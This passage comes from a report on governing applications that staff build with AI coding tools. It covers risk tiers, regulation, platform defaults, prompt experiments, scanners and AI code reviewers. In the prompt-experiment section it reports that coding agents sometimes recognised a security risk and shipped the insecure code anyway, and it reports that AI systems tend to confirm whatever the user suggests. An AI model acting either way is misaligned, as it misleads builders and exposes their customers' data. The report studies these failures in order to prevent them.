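| Internal dashboard | 1 | 1 | 2 | No | 2 |
| Customer portal | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Payment script | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | 3 |

The script is by far the smallest and has no web page. At an error rate of 2% per line, it has a 55% chance of containing at least one error, while the portal almost certainly contains one, but the script's errors affect payments. Spreadsheet errors have caused similar payment mistakes. In 2026 a spreadsheet upload error led the city of Austin to overpay 675 employees, and Sutter County in California received about $105 million in education money instead of $25 million because one row had shifted in a file. The script is easier to check, though, because a programmer can read all 40 lines in one sitting.

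The dashboard's tier depends on how people use it. If the finance department starts copying its totals into the accounts, the decision score rises to 3. If the builder publishes it without a login, outsiders can reach it and it also moves to tier 3. To check that an application is internal, the approver should open its address from a computer that isn't logged in rather than take the builder's word, since several of the applications in the Red Access scan were also internal tools.

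| Tier | Before people rely on it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory entry, named owner, confirmation that it holds nothing confidential | The owner confirms the answers once a year |
| 2 | Also a written list of rules, a test by someone other than the builder, an automatic scan and a check that strangers can't get in | A second person approves each change; the owner reviews the tier twice a year |
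| 3 | Also a professional's reading of the code for logins, permissions and payments, an attempt to break in, and a trial on invented data | A professional approves each change; somebody monitors errors and logs and has tested the backup |

Even after thorough code review, the payment script also needs a limit on what it can pay without a person's approval and a comparison of each week's total with a figure that the script didn't produce. Sutter County discovered its $80 million surplus because people there knew roughly what to expect.

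### Official guidance in 2026

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its guidance on vibe coding in October 2026 for anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees it. It advises organisations to weigh the benefits against the risks before they start, and to require more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. Its low-risk examples are a prototype and an internal tool that uses no sensitive data, and its high-risk example is a login tool that handles secrets or personal information or supports critical infrastructure. The Centre says technical expertise is still needed to make software secure and reliable enough for live use, which is a reason to keep a professional involved with applications in the highest risk tier.

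The Centre also warns that AI systems tend to agree with the user, which it calls sycophancy. A builder's report that the AI confirmed the portal is secure therefore gives the approver almost no evidence, particularly if the builder's question suggested the answer. The Centre recommends asking neutral questions.

In a June statement on the most advanced AI models, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) listed unapproved use of AI tools among the risks that arise inside organisations, and asked for sustained attention from leaders as well as the IT department. The Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), part of joint guidance with agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes AI agents as useful for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, a description that does not fit changes to live payment software.

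According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in March that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations. He called for toolmakers to produce secure code by default, for hosting companies to contain the damage bad code can do, and for fixed rules that limit what a program may do even after an attacker has taken it over. Such rules would suit the payment script well. The agency's head, Richard Horne, argued at the same time that software written by hand is consistently vulnerable, so AI tools trained to write secure code could be an improvement.

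Guidance doesn't guarantee that practice changes. In November 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told public authorities to stop releasing original spreadsheets in reply to freedom-of-information requests. Thorne and Collins list later cases in which a council exposed 625 people's details in hidden worksheets, a hospital trust released three years of staff sickness records and another council disclosed about 6,500 lines on people in homeless accommodation. The warning may have prevented other leaks, but some offices plainly had no check on outgoing files.

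### Legal duties that stay with the organisation

Data protection law applies to internal tools. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes an employer responsible for personal data about its staff as well as its customers, and *Vibe coding in the enterprise*, a page from the compliance company heyData, stresses that tools built quickly are not exempt. An employer must also give people a copy of their data, or in many cases erase it, when they ask. heyData points out that an employer can do this only if it knows which systems hold the data, and a search will almost certainly miss an unregistered portal. An inventory therefore helps with a legal duty as well as with security.

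Using an AI doesn't shift any of this responsibility. *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, concludes from the Spanish regulator's guidance that more technical autonomy does not mean less legal responsibility. Some uses also call for a new or updated data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

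Rules on financial reporting apply mainly to internal tools, because companies use them to prepare their accounts. For a company listed in the United States, the payment script would probably count among the controls that managers must assess, but the repair dashboard would not until somebody used its figures in the accounts. ICAEW, an accountancy body, tells its members in *Cyber dangers of agents and vibe coding* that AI-written code needs critical review, including for security.

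Product security law mostly doesn't cover internal tools. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, covers software and connected devices that a company supplies to others on the EU market, not tools that it makes and uses itself. The Act generally doesn't cover a customer website either, unless the website is part of a product. For example, if the assistant's firm sold ovens that customers operated through the portal, the Act could cover the portal. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, expects AI-written code to end up in widely distributed applications, where these duties do apply.

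### Reserving live software for professionals, or letting staff build

An employer could let only professionals put software into use and limit everyone else to prototypes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *6th March 2025*, enjoys vibe coding and recommends it for trying out ideas, but thinks it doesn't produce code that people can maintain in live use, and that developers must answer for the code they put their names to. The audit by Deng and colleagues supports him on security, and so does a 2025 warning from British officials to government software engineers, who are professionals. The officials said that AI assistants may introduce unacceptable risks if a team develops, maintains and releases a service from a single environment, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants*. Many app-building platforms work this way.

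The main objection to a ban is that people may keep building applications in secret. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG* warns government leaders that prohibiting or delaying AI coding tools risks unregulated use. The warning concerns developers, but it probably applies even more to the assistant, who can open an account at home and might otherwise wait months for an engineer to build a portal. A ban also undermines an amnesty, because anyone who registers an application is admitting to breaking a rule.

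Zeltser argues that security teams can stop acting as gatekeepers, and gives the online marketplace Etsy as an example. When Etsy began releasing code dozens of times a day, its security team had to find alternatives to stopping each release for review. But Etsy's developers were engineers who could understand a security warning and fix the fault. An employer of non-expert builders has to cope with missing knowledge as well as speed.

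Letting staff build within limits relies on somebody to rank each application correctly and notice when its use changes. Builders are poor at both, and a dashboard can become a service for customers without anyone deciding that it should. The limits therefore have to work without the builder's judgment wherever possible. For example, an employer can provide a workspace where only administrators can publish to the open internet, and can refuse to issue keys to the payment system.

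Both policies leave the top tier to professionals, so they differ less than their supporters suggest. They differ over the dashboard and the many applications like it. Letting staff build these is the better choice if the employer keeps an inventory and carries out the tier 2 checks. An employer that can't spare anyone for the checks should be stricter, say so openly and offer a faster official route. Either way, repeating the discovery exercise after six months will show whether the rule has reduced the number of unregistered applications.

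### Who answers for an exposed application

In their replies to Red Access, the platforms placed the responsibility on the builder. Lovable said it gives people the tools to build securely, but an application's configuration is ultimately its creator's responsibility. Wix described switching off Base44's access controls as a deliberate action by the user.

Critics answer that builders can't be expected to use a setting whose importance they don't understand. The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless users changed the setting. That doesn't contradict Wix if Base44 wasn't one of them. Zvi compares the exposures to those at Verizon and the many other companies that left data open in Amazon's S3 storage service. PPC Land recounts that people in the security industry partly blamed Amazon's design of the settings, because so many customers had made the same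 mistake. Microsoft in effect conceded much the same point when it changed the Power Apps default after the 2021 exposure.

A more useful way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the fault most easily. A platform can make new applications private and warn builders who are about to publish a table of names, and it can build these protections once for millions of people. Only the assistant knows which customers may see each other's orders, so it is fair to hold her responsible for specifying this, but not for judging whether the code enforces it.

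Her employer can arrange for someone able to judge it. It also decides whether staff have a safe place to build and enough time to check their work, and it either chose to let the portal handle customer data or failed to notice that it did. The law also mostly holds the employer responsible, because customers whose data leaks will have dealt with the firm and may never have heard of the platform. Depending on the contract, the firm may be able to recover some of its losses from a platform whose defaults misled the builder, but it still has to notify the regulator and the customers itself.

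## Choosing a platform and instructing the AI

An employer can prevent many of these faults before the AI writes any code. It can choose a platform whose default settings protect builders who know nothing about security, and it can give the AI instructions that supply the requirements builders leave out. The platform comes first because its settings apply to every application staff build there, even when nobody remembers to give the AI instructions.

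### What the platforms do by default

Platforms change their settings often. These are the ones that Lovable and Replit described in their documentation as of December 2026.

| | Lovable | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open a newly published application | Anyone with the link, unless somebody changes the setting | Anyone, if it comes from a personal workspace; only people with access, if it comes from an organisation's workspace |
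| Company login | Business and Enterprise customers choose which login methods applications may offer | Replit handles sign-in for private applications; Enterprise customers can connect their own identity system |
| Secrets | Detects a key that the builder pastes into the chat and helps store it on the server | Has a separate store for keys and checks the files the agent changes for keys written into the code |
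| Test and live data | One database for both | Separate databases |
| Critical security findings at publication | A warning, or a block if an administrator turns it on | A block or a warning, depending on a setting that Enterprise customers can enforce |

Lovable has two access settings that are easy to confuse. One covers a project's code and chat history, and since late 2025 it has kept new projects closed to outsiders by default. The other controls who can visit the published application, and it defaults to "Anyone", according to Lovable's *Privacy & security settings*. Administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans can change this default, but applications that are already public stay public. Anyone with a preview link can also open the unfinished version of a private application without an account, unless the link has a password. Only Enterprise customers can turn these links off,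 so on other plans an approver should ask whether any are active.

Several platforms offer safer settings to organisations than to individuals. Replit makes applications from a personal workspace public by default and those from an organisation's workspace private. Its Enterprise customers can also block public publishing, with exceptions that administrators can review and revoke. According to Base44's *Managing access*, the platform suggests a setting for each application, and only paying customers can make one private. Netlify has a role for internal builders that doesn't let them publish to production. The sales assistant therefore gets the weakest protection if she opens her own account, which is a good reason for her employer to give her a workspace.

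The best login for an internal tool is the one staff already use for other work. Single sign-on lets them log in to an application with their company account, so someone who leaves the firm loses access when the IT department closes that account. Lovable supports single sign-on and also lets an application recognise a colleague already logged in to the company's Lovable workspace. Either would suit the repair dashboard. The portal's customers have no accounts at the firm, so the portal needs its own login, preferably the platform's ready-made one.

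### Closed tables and separate databases

Supabase has tightened its database defaults in stages. Supabase (2026) reported in January that row-level security was on by default for tables created in its dashboard. Tables a coding agent created by other means could still start without it, unless the project's owner had set up a trigger, a rule inside the database, to turn it on automatically. Builders rarely create tables by hand, so this default did little to protect them.

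In April Supabase announced a new default for access to tables, however they are created. Under the old default, web pages could reach almost every new table through Supabase's automatic interface as soon as it existed. Under the new one, they can't reach a table until the code contains a grant, a command that names who may use it. Supabase scheduled the change for new projects from 30 May and for existing projects on 30 October, but existing tables keep the access they had. Supabase said it made the change because agents and AI platforms now create tables without a person reviewing them. Microsoft made a similar fix after the Power Apps exposure.

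A grant gives access to a table, and row-level security then decides which records each visitor can access. If the grant is missing, the application fails with an error message that includes the command to add it. Supabase says this helps agents correct the mistake themselves. But the command in Supabase's own example gives access to visitors who haven't logged in, and an agent that copies it while row-level security is off will expose every record in the table. An approver should therefore ask about both the grants and row-level security.

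Supabase also issues two kinds of key. A publishable key gives limited access and may appear in the browser, while a secret key must stay on the server. If Supabase detects a secret key in a public GitHub project, it revokes the key and tells the owner.

Replit and Lovable now differ most in how they handle live data. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes one database for building, which the agent can change, and another for the published application, which the agent can only read. When a builder publishes, Replit flags database changes that could delete data, offers to try them on a temporary copy of the live system, and makes them once the builder approves. Publishing carries over row-level security rules but not grants, so permissions can differ between the two databases. This setup prevents accidental damage, but the AI can still read customer records, which matters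 if they are medical.

Lovable tried separate test and live databases, but on 23 October 2026 it moved every project with its built-in back end to a single database. The replacement feature, drafts, lets a builder try out different versions of an application but doesn't supply a second database. When a builder accepts a draft, Lovable immediately changes the structure of the live database, even if the builder hasn't published anything yet.

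This is a serious drawback for the portal, which needs a trial on invented data. Lovable's *What if I want to test changes to my database* suggests linking a second Lovable project to a second Supabase database, testing changes there and then making them again in the real one. This works, but somebody has to repeat each change correctly. For an application in the top tier, I expect most employers would find a platform that provides both databases simpler to supervise.

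An engineer can also prepare a safe template, a starting project with the company login, closed tables and sensible permission rules already in place. Lovable lets people in the same workspace reuse code from one another's projects. The experiments on existing back ends showed that coding agents tend to copy the security practices in the code they find, whether good or bad. A good template should therefore make the code an agent adds more secure, but flaws in a template would spread to every department that uses it.

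### Making the AI do the same work again

Deng and colleagues also tested which instructions prevent the vulnerabilities they had found in their audit. They selected 70 of the 1,186 at random from seven of the eight causes, leaving out the eighth, invented technical details, because it was hard to reproduce. For each of the 70, they restored the project to its state just before the vulnerability appeared, asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the vulnerability, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar one came back.

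The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, with a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. One added a security skill, a file of written guidance that an agent consults while it works. Three repeats of each combination gave 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Configuration | Runs in which the fault returned, of 210 | Share |
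|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Baseline plus a security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Baseline plus a request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Baseline plus a request that the agent review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Strongest model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weakest model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

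Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate and worked as well as the whole skill. The sample deliberately overrepresented the rarer causes, but when each cause is weighted by how common it was in the audit, the rate still falls from about 25% at baseline to about 8% with the production-ready request.

Even 11% is too high to rely on. If building the portal gives the AI ten independent opportunities to make this mistake, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%, compared with 95% at the baseline rate. The researchers also looked only for the old fault, so a run that avoided it could have introduced a different one. They didn't report whether the new code worked.

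The results varied a good deal by cause.

| Cause of the original fault | Runs per configuration | Baseline | Production-ready | Security skill | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 66 | 24% | 6% | 9% | 36% |
| Demo-oriented design | 42 | 31% | 12% | 12% | 55% |
| Incomplete change propagation | 30 | 13% | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| Side effects of fixing a function | 27 | 48% | 26% | 26% | 56% |
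| Forgotten obligations | 21 | 29% | 14% | 29% | 52% |
| Security that depends on the user | 12 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Insecure instructions | 12 | 8% | 25% | 0% | 58% |

Repairs remained the weak point. Faults that had originally come from fixing something else returned in about a quarter of runs, even under the best configurations. The skill did not help with postponed tasks. Each row with 12 runs covers only four vulnerabilities, so the apparent harm from "ready for production" in those rows (three runs against one) could easily be chance.

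### Why detail hurt and a stronger model didn't help

The detailed prompt asked for the same feature as the short one, but in professional terms and with technical instructions. After reading the agents' working records, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed such a specification more literally and had less room to use its own judgment about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. A builder might well supply such details by asking one AI to write an impressive specification and pasting it into another.

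Neither the detailed prompts nor the short ones in the experiment included the security requirement. Because no one tested a detailed prompt that did, the experiment doesn't show that every long prompt is harmful. A builder is safer describing what customers may and may not do, which she knows, than telling the AI how to build the software.

Changing from the weakest model to the middle one lowered the rate from 39.5% to 25.7%, but the strongest did no better. Sol repeated fewer of the faults that came from putting quick results first (29% against 38%) but more of those that came from missing knowledge (26% against 20%). These pairs of figures come from 69 and 90 runs, so neither difference is reliable. An employer should avoid the cheapest model for anything with customer data, but paying for the most expensive one won't solve the problem.

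Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped either. For hidden security rules, there were 16 faults in 66 runs with or without the review. Spreadsheet authors also miss their own omissions. Deng and colleagues recommend a more specific check before release, covering logins, permissions, user input, secrets and postponed tasks. That seems sensible, though they didn't test it.

Three identical runs also gave different results in 123 of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and configuration, so one secure result from a prompt is weak evidence that the same prompt will work next time.

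### When the AI sees the risk and carries on

In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a fault, the agent explicitly identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation to fix the problem later. A professional might act on such a note, but the assistant building her new request form doesn't read the code and could easily skip a warning at the end of a long message.

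Deng and colleagues propose a blocking rule, under which an agent that has noticed an unresolved risk can't finish the task until somebody deals with it. In their experiment, this rule could have prevented at most the 90 cases in which the agent noticed the risk, which would have cut the overall rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. It would not have stopped the other 344, because the agent never acknowledged the problem in those runs. The researchers therefore also want to turn recurring requirements, such as permission checks on the server, into rules that software can check at every stage.

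A check of this kind can also run between building and publishing. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that examines the files to be published and blocks their release if it finds, for example, a password in the code. Xie designed it after Anthropic published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source through a packaging mistake in March 2026. In a test on eight invented projects, it blocked the seven faulty ones and passed the clean one. The test was small and easy, and the program doesn't examine permissions, so a portal that showed customers each other's requests could pass. Xie's argument that "enforcement that depends on human review is not enforcement at all" is still persuasive for builders who can't read code.

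The platforms also check applications for security problems before publishing, but these checks are incomplete and builders can bypass them. On most Lovable plans, a builder with critical findings can click "Publish anyway" unless an administrator has turned on blocking, which is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. Lovable automatically checks database rules and code packages before publishing, but its advanced checks, which read the application's own code, run only when somebody starts or schedules them. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar setting that blocks publishing until somebody resolves or dismisses each critical problem. Builders can get past either block by dismissing a finding they don't understand. An employer should turn on blocking and have someone other than the builder read the dismissed findings.

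### What security advice costs in working code

Security advice can also make an agent worse at the job itself. In a further experiment on SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet three levels of advice. The first was the general reminder to consider security that all their agents received. In the second, the agent picked the likely weaknesses from a long list, then wrote the code with those in mind. In the third, the researchers told it exactly which type of weakness to avoid.

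| Advice | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the exact weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Across 186 tasks, having the agent name the security risks first produced about five more secure solutions but about 13 fewer working ones. Some insecure solutions became secure, while some that had been both working and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused on security and neglected ordinary requirements. It also named seven weaknesses per task, when there was usually only one, and still often missed the right one.

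Later results are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues found that one sentence asking for security nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure. Sol is a much newer model than Claude 4 Sonnet, and its baseline request had no security advice, whereas Zhao and colleagues' baseline already included some. A first reminder may help more than further advice.

For the portal, losing some working code is an acceptable tradeoff, because the assistant will notice a broken button. The danger comes when she reports it and the agent repairs it, because old faults came back most often during repairs. The instructions therefore have to apply to every request, not just the first.

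### Instructions for the customer portal

The assistant could give the AI the following instructions, or her employer could put them in a template or a skill. Agents don't reliably remember earlier requirements as a project grows, so these instructions belong in the platform's standing instructions. Most of them specify what must be true and leave the method to the AI. Only the request for production-ready code uses wording that Deng and colleagues tested, and nobody has tested the full set together.

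| Instruction | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Real customers will use this portal. Make it ready for production. | Shortcuts that are acceptable only in a demonstration |
| Customers may see and change only their own company's repair requests. Our repair staff may see all of them. Nobody else may see any. | One customer reading another's requests |
| Before you build, ask me in plain language who at each customer may see prices and photographs, and what should happen when someone leaves. | Rules that only the firm knows, and former employees who keep their access |
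| Enforce these rules on the server and in the database, for every page, file and function, including the ones that already exist. | Rules that a visitor can bypass in the browser, and older functions left open |
| Use the platform's own login. | Home-made logins and badly stored passwords |
| Keep all keys and passwords on the server and out of anything we publish. | Secrets that visitors can copy |
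| Treat everything that customers type or upload as possibly hostile. | Injection and harmful files |
| Use invented customers until I say that we are going live. | Experiments on real records |
| Never loosen a rule to make something work. If you see no other way, stop and ask me. | Repairs that weaken access control |
| If I ask for something unsafe, don't do it. Tell me why and suggest an alternative. | Insecure instructions from the builder |
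| Before you call the work finished, list every postponed task and every risk you noticed. Don't publish while any of them is open. | Forgotten tasks, and risks that the AI recognised but left in place |

The last line depends on the agent's own account of its work, so the platform's block on critical findings should also be on. The second line and the assistant's answers to the third make up most of the written list of rules that an application in the upper two tiers needs. She should save the list outside the chat, where whoever tests the portal can find it.

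## Checking the code with scanners and AI reviewers

The old fault returned in 11% of runs even with the best instructions that Deng and colleagues tried, so the finished code needs checking too. The easiest checks are automatic. Scanners apply prewritten rules, while AI reviewers read the code and reason about what it does. A builder can run either one without understanding code, but some of the findings will be wrong, and she won't know which faults both checks missed.

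### Four kinds of scanner

| Scanner | What it examines | What it could find in the portal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner | The text of the files | A payment key in the code of a web page | Keys in an unusual format |
| Dependency check | The list of ready-made packages | A package with a published hole | Holes that nobody has reported, and faults in the portal's own code |
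| Static analysis | The portal's own code | Typed text that goes straight into a database command | Rules that should exist but don't |
| Scan of the running site | The site's replies to requests from outside | A folder of photographs that anyone can open | Pages behind a login, unless it has an account |

Secret scanners such as GitLeaks and TruffleHog look for text in the format of a password, key or token. Many suppliers give their keys a fixed format, which makes them easy to recognise. The secret scanner in Xie's VibeGuard looks for the formats of keys from Amazon's cloud service and the payment company Stripe, among others, and ignores obvious placeholders. Xie expects it to miss disguised keys and to flag fake ones in test files. It would probably have missed the key that one agent in the 200-application audit disguised by shifting its letters.

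A dependency check compares an application's packages and their versions with public records of known vulnerabilities. It works well for documented vulnerabilities but cannot find new ones. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package that many web applications use to exchange data with servers. A dependency check could not detect those versions until somebody reported them.

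Static analysis examines code automatically without running it, so it misses faults that appear only in operation. A scan of the running site tests it from outside by opening pages, submitting odd input to forms and examining the replies. It can catch a wrong hosting setting that appears nowhere in the code. Without a login, it can reach little of the portal beyond the front page. Even with one customer's login, it can't detect that a repair request belongs to another customer unless somebody has specified which requests belong to whom.

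### Why an unsafe query is easier to find than a missing rule

Suppose the portal has a search box, and the code builds a database command by inserting whatever the customer types into it. A customer who types part of a command instead of a search word can make the database execute it. Safe code passes the typed text separately, as a value that the database never treats as a command.

The unsafe version has a recognisable form, and Semgrep, a widely used static analysis tool, looks for such forms directly in the code, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) explains. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), GitHub's CodeQL turns the code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, which map where each value comes from and where it goes. A CodeQL query can therefore follow the customer's text from the search box through several functions to the application's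 database, even if no single line looks wrong.

The function that displays a repair request receives a request number, fetches the record and returns it. The secure version also checks that the request belongs to the customer's own company. Without that check, the function still works and has the same form as a correct function that displays a public oven manual, so a scanner rule that flagged every function without an ownership check would flag the manual function too. Repair requests need the check because they are private, which is stated in the assistant's written list of rules but not in the code.

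Scanners can still catch some access control faults. Row-level security is a setting, so a program can detect when it is off for the table of requests. But a rule that lets every logged-in customer read every request will pass a scan that only checks whether a rule exists.

Aurigemma and Panko compare spreadsheet-checking software to a spell checker, which catches "theb" for "then" but not "them" for "then". A code scanner can't be expected to notice a missing permission rule, just as a spell checker can't be expected to notice that a letter lacks a paragraph.

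### How many faults scanners find, and how many they invent

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares scanner results with manual labels on AI-written code. The researchers looked for one particular weakness in each sample and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of the vulnerable samples, and 52% of its flags were correct.

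| Scanner | Vulnerable samples found, of 39 | Vulnerable samples missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 13 | 26 | 7 |
| Semgrep | 21 | 18 | 19 |

Semgrep flagged about 40 samples, almost exactly the number that were vulnerable, but about half of its flags were false positives. An approver who compared only the totals would think Semgrep was very accurate.

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026). Researchers inspected 40 outputs, about half of which CodeQL had flagged, and found one false alarm and two misses. In one miss, another omission, the code didn't check that it had received the memory it asked for. CodeQL probably did better partly because the test targeted known types of weakness, using queries that researchers had already inspected and corrected.

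Blain and Noiseux (2026) report far worse results in *Broken by Default*. They had AI models write 250 short programs and used a mathematical solver to find inputs that would make them fail. The solver proved faults in 90 programs, and six established scanners together missed 88 of these. Most of the faults were in C programs in which a calculation of how much memory to reserve could produce a number too large for the computer to store. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the solver-based tool, and few builders' applications contain C, so their result is a poor guide to the portal. It does show a type of fault that the scanners' rules didn't cover.

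These results are hard to combine into one detection rate, because the rate depends mostly on whether somebody has written a rule for the weakness. An approver should assume a rate close to zero for missing permission checks that depend on a firm's own customers.

### What spreadsheet auditing software caught

Spreadsheet researchers have also tested software that marks suspicious cells. In an experiment that Aurigemma and Panko describe, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet, ran 11 auditing tools on it and had 65 experienced users inspect it by hand. On average, the tools caught 27% of the errors and the users caught 37%, but the tools and the users did better on different kinds of errors.

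| Planted error | Caught by people | Caught by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Calculation in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| All 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

Tools did best on errors that could be detected in the file but that nobody would notice on the screen, while people did best when they had to understand what the formula was for.

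A tool's measured detection rate can also depend heavily on which errors are used to test it. Nixon and O'Hara put 17 errors into a real company's spreadsheet, and the two best tools caught 84% and 80% of them. Aurigemma and Panko suspected that researchers tend to plant the errors that tools look for, so they used 97 errors that students had made by accident. Five other students, who knew where the errors were, ran two tools over the spreadsheets and judged whether each tool had flagged each error usefully. The tools did so in five of 970 cases (0.5%). Separate students who inspected the same spreadsheets without tools found 56% of the errors. Most of the errors came from a wrong plan, which leaves a formula that looks normal.

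The Dartmouth group's audit of 50 workbooks contradicts this. Software found 80% of the errors the audit identified, and reading the formulas found only 18%. But the auditors ran the software first, so its share includes errors that a reader might also have found, and the percentages leave out errors that nobody found. More than half of the software's share came from maps of each workbook's structure, which a person had to interpret, whereas Aurigemma and Panko tested only automatic flagging. Together, the studies suggest that the software is more useful for showing a person where to look than for deciding whether a spreadsheet is right.

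A scan can also do harm if people stop checking the code after running one. For *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed eight auditors at a large Dutch firm a tool that colours sheets by risk. One commented, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." A page of green ticks on an app-building platform may lead a builder, who has less training than the auditor, to the same conclusion.

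### An AI audit step by step

An AI reviewer can notice that a table contains patients' names and that the function reading it never checks who is asking. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that conventional scanners compare code with known signatures, while Anthropic presents its own tool as tracing how data and components interact. The 339 access control failures in the audit by Deng and colleagues show that AI reviewers can find many such faults, given enough effort and a way to remove false alarms.

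The researchers used coding agents from two different suppliers, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub Copilot. They gave each agent two sets of security instructions, one from OpenAI and one from a popular public collection that also runs conventional scanners, so each of the 200 applications got four audits. Each audit first identified the technologies the application used, then started specialised agents for them.

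| Stage | Reports left | Per application |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports from 800 audits | 11,150 | 56 |
| After merging | 2,125 | 11 |
| After automated validation | 1,287 | 6.4 |
| After two human reviewers | 1,186 | 5.9 |

The large drop at the merging stage is a poor measure of accuracy, because the four audits often described the same fault in different words. The researchers also excluded any fault that AI had not introduced.

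Another agent validated the candidates by checking whether anything a visitor controls could reach the faulty code and whether a safeguard blocked it. It then tried to build a harmless test against the live site. It removed 838 candidates, or 39%. Two of the researchers with security expertise then separately examined every remaining candidate, reading the code and trying the site, and removed another 101.

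By this standard, 56% of the 2,125 distinct candidates were real. A builder who ran the same four audits and merged the results without validating them would therefore get about 11 findings for a typical application, about six of them real.

Validation can remove false alarms but can't find faults the audits missed, so the researchers tested for misses separately. In one test, the blind audit of 20 applications, two outside researchers found nothing new. When something happens in none of *n* trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The upper limit on the share of applications in which such experts would find something new is therefore about 3/20, or 15%. This limit doesn't account for faults that both the experts and the AI tend to overlook.

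In the other test, the four audits found 95.7% of the known faults in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for security practice. The share would probably be lower for an unknown portal, because most of the shop's faults are public and the models may have learned about them in training. To reduce this problem, the researchers used some faults that became public after the models were trained.

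The 800 audits took 128 hours of computing and 2.85 billion tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. That is about 39 minutes and 14 million tokens per application, which an employer could afford for its important applications. The two experts' work is harder to copy, and the researchers did not report how many hours it took.

### Review products tested by people who don't sell them

Most commercial AI reviewers examine one change to a program at a time, which is how professional teams work. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 174 real defects from 11 open-source Python projects. Programmers had found and fixed each defect after it was in the product. The researchers, who work for the cloud company Nutanix, had AI review the change that introduced each defect. They built eight reviewers from four models and also tested Google's commercial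 product, Gemini Code Assist.

The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Reviewers using the two strongest models found between 46% and 49% of high-severity defects. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own review improved detection with all four models. Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team judging it by its comments would have been satisfied without knowing how much it missed. Pereira and colleagues advise using these agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes go in.

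The strongest model in the test, GPT-5.2, is well behind the newest ones, so today's reviewers may do better. An agent may also have found a different, real defect in the same change, which the detection rate doesn't count. But the researchers left out defects that an AI judged impossible to recognise from the code alone. Breaking a rule that only the assistant knows, such as which hotel employees may see prices, would be such a defect, so the one-third figure is too high for faults of that kind.

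False alarms are common in these products. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, the most installed code review application on GitHub. The comments came from 239 projects up to September 2025, and each had drawn a reply from a developer. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. Rejected comments were often wrong, redundant, outside the scope of the change, or at odds with how the project did things. Even among comments about how the program worked, rather than its style or structure, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid.

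Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on code in those projects got a reply. Developers may have fixed or ignored many of the others without replying, so 56.3% is not the false-alarm rate for all its comments. The study found that the share of comments developers accepted rose over time. These developers could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but a non-expert builder has no basis for rejecting a bad one.

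Several AI reviewers together find more problems than one does alone. Vaughan (2026), in *The Code Review Agent Benchmark*, summarises a separate test in which OpenAI's Codex passed 20.1% of the checks and four agents combined passed 41.5%. None of the four passed the remaining 58.5%.

### What the laboratories report about their own tools

Anthropic uses its review system on nearly every internal code change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the system came into use, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Of changes over 1,000 lines, 84% got findings, with an average of 7.5. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, and a person still has to approve the change. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, several agents each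 look for a different class of problem, then a verification step checks each finding against how the code behaves.

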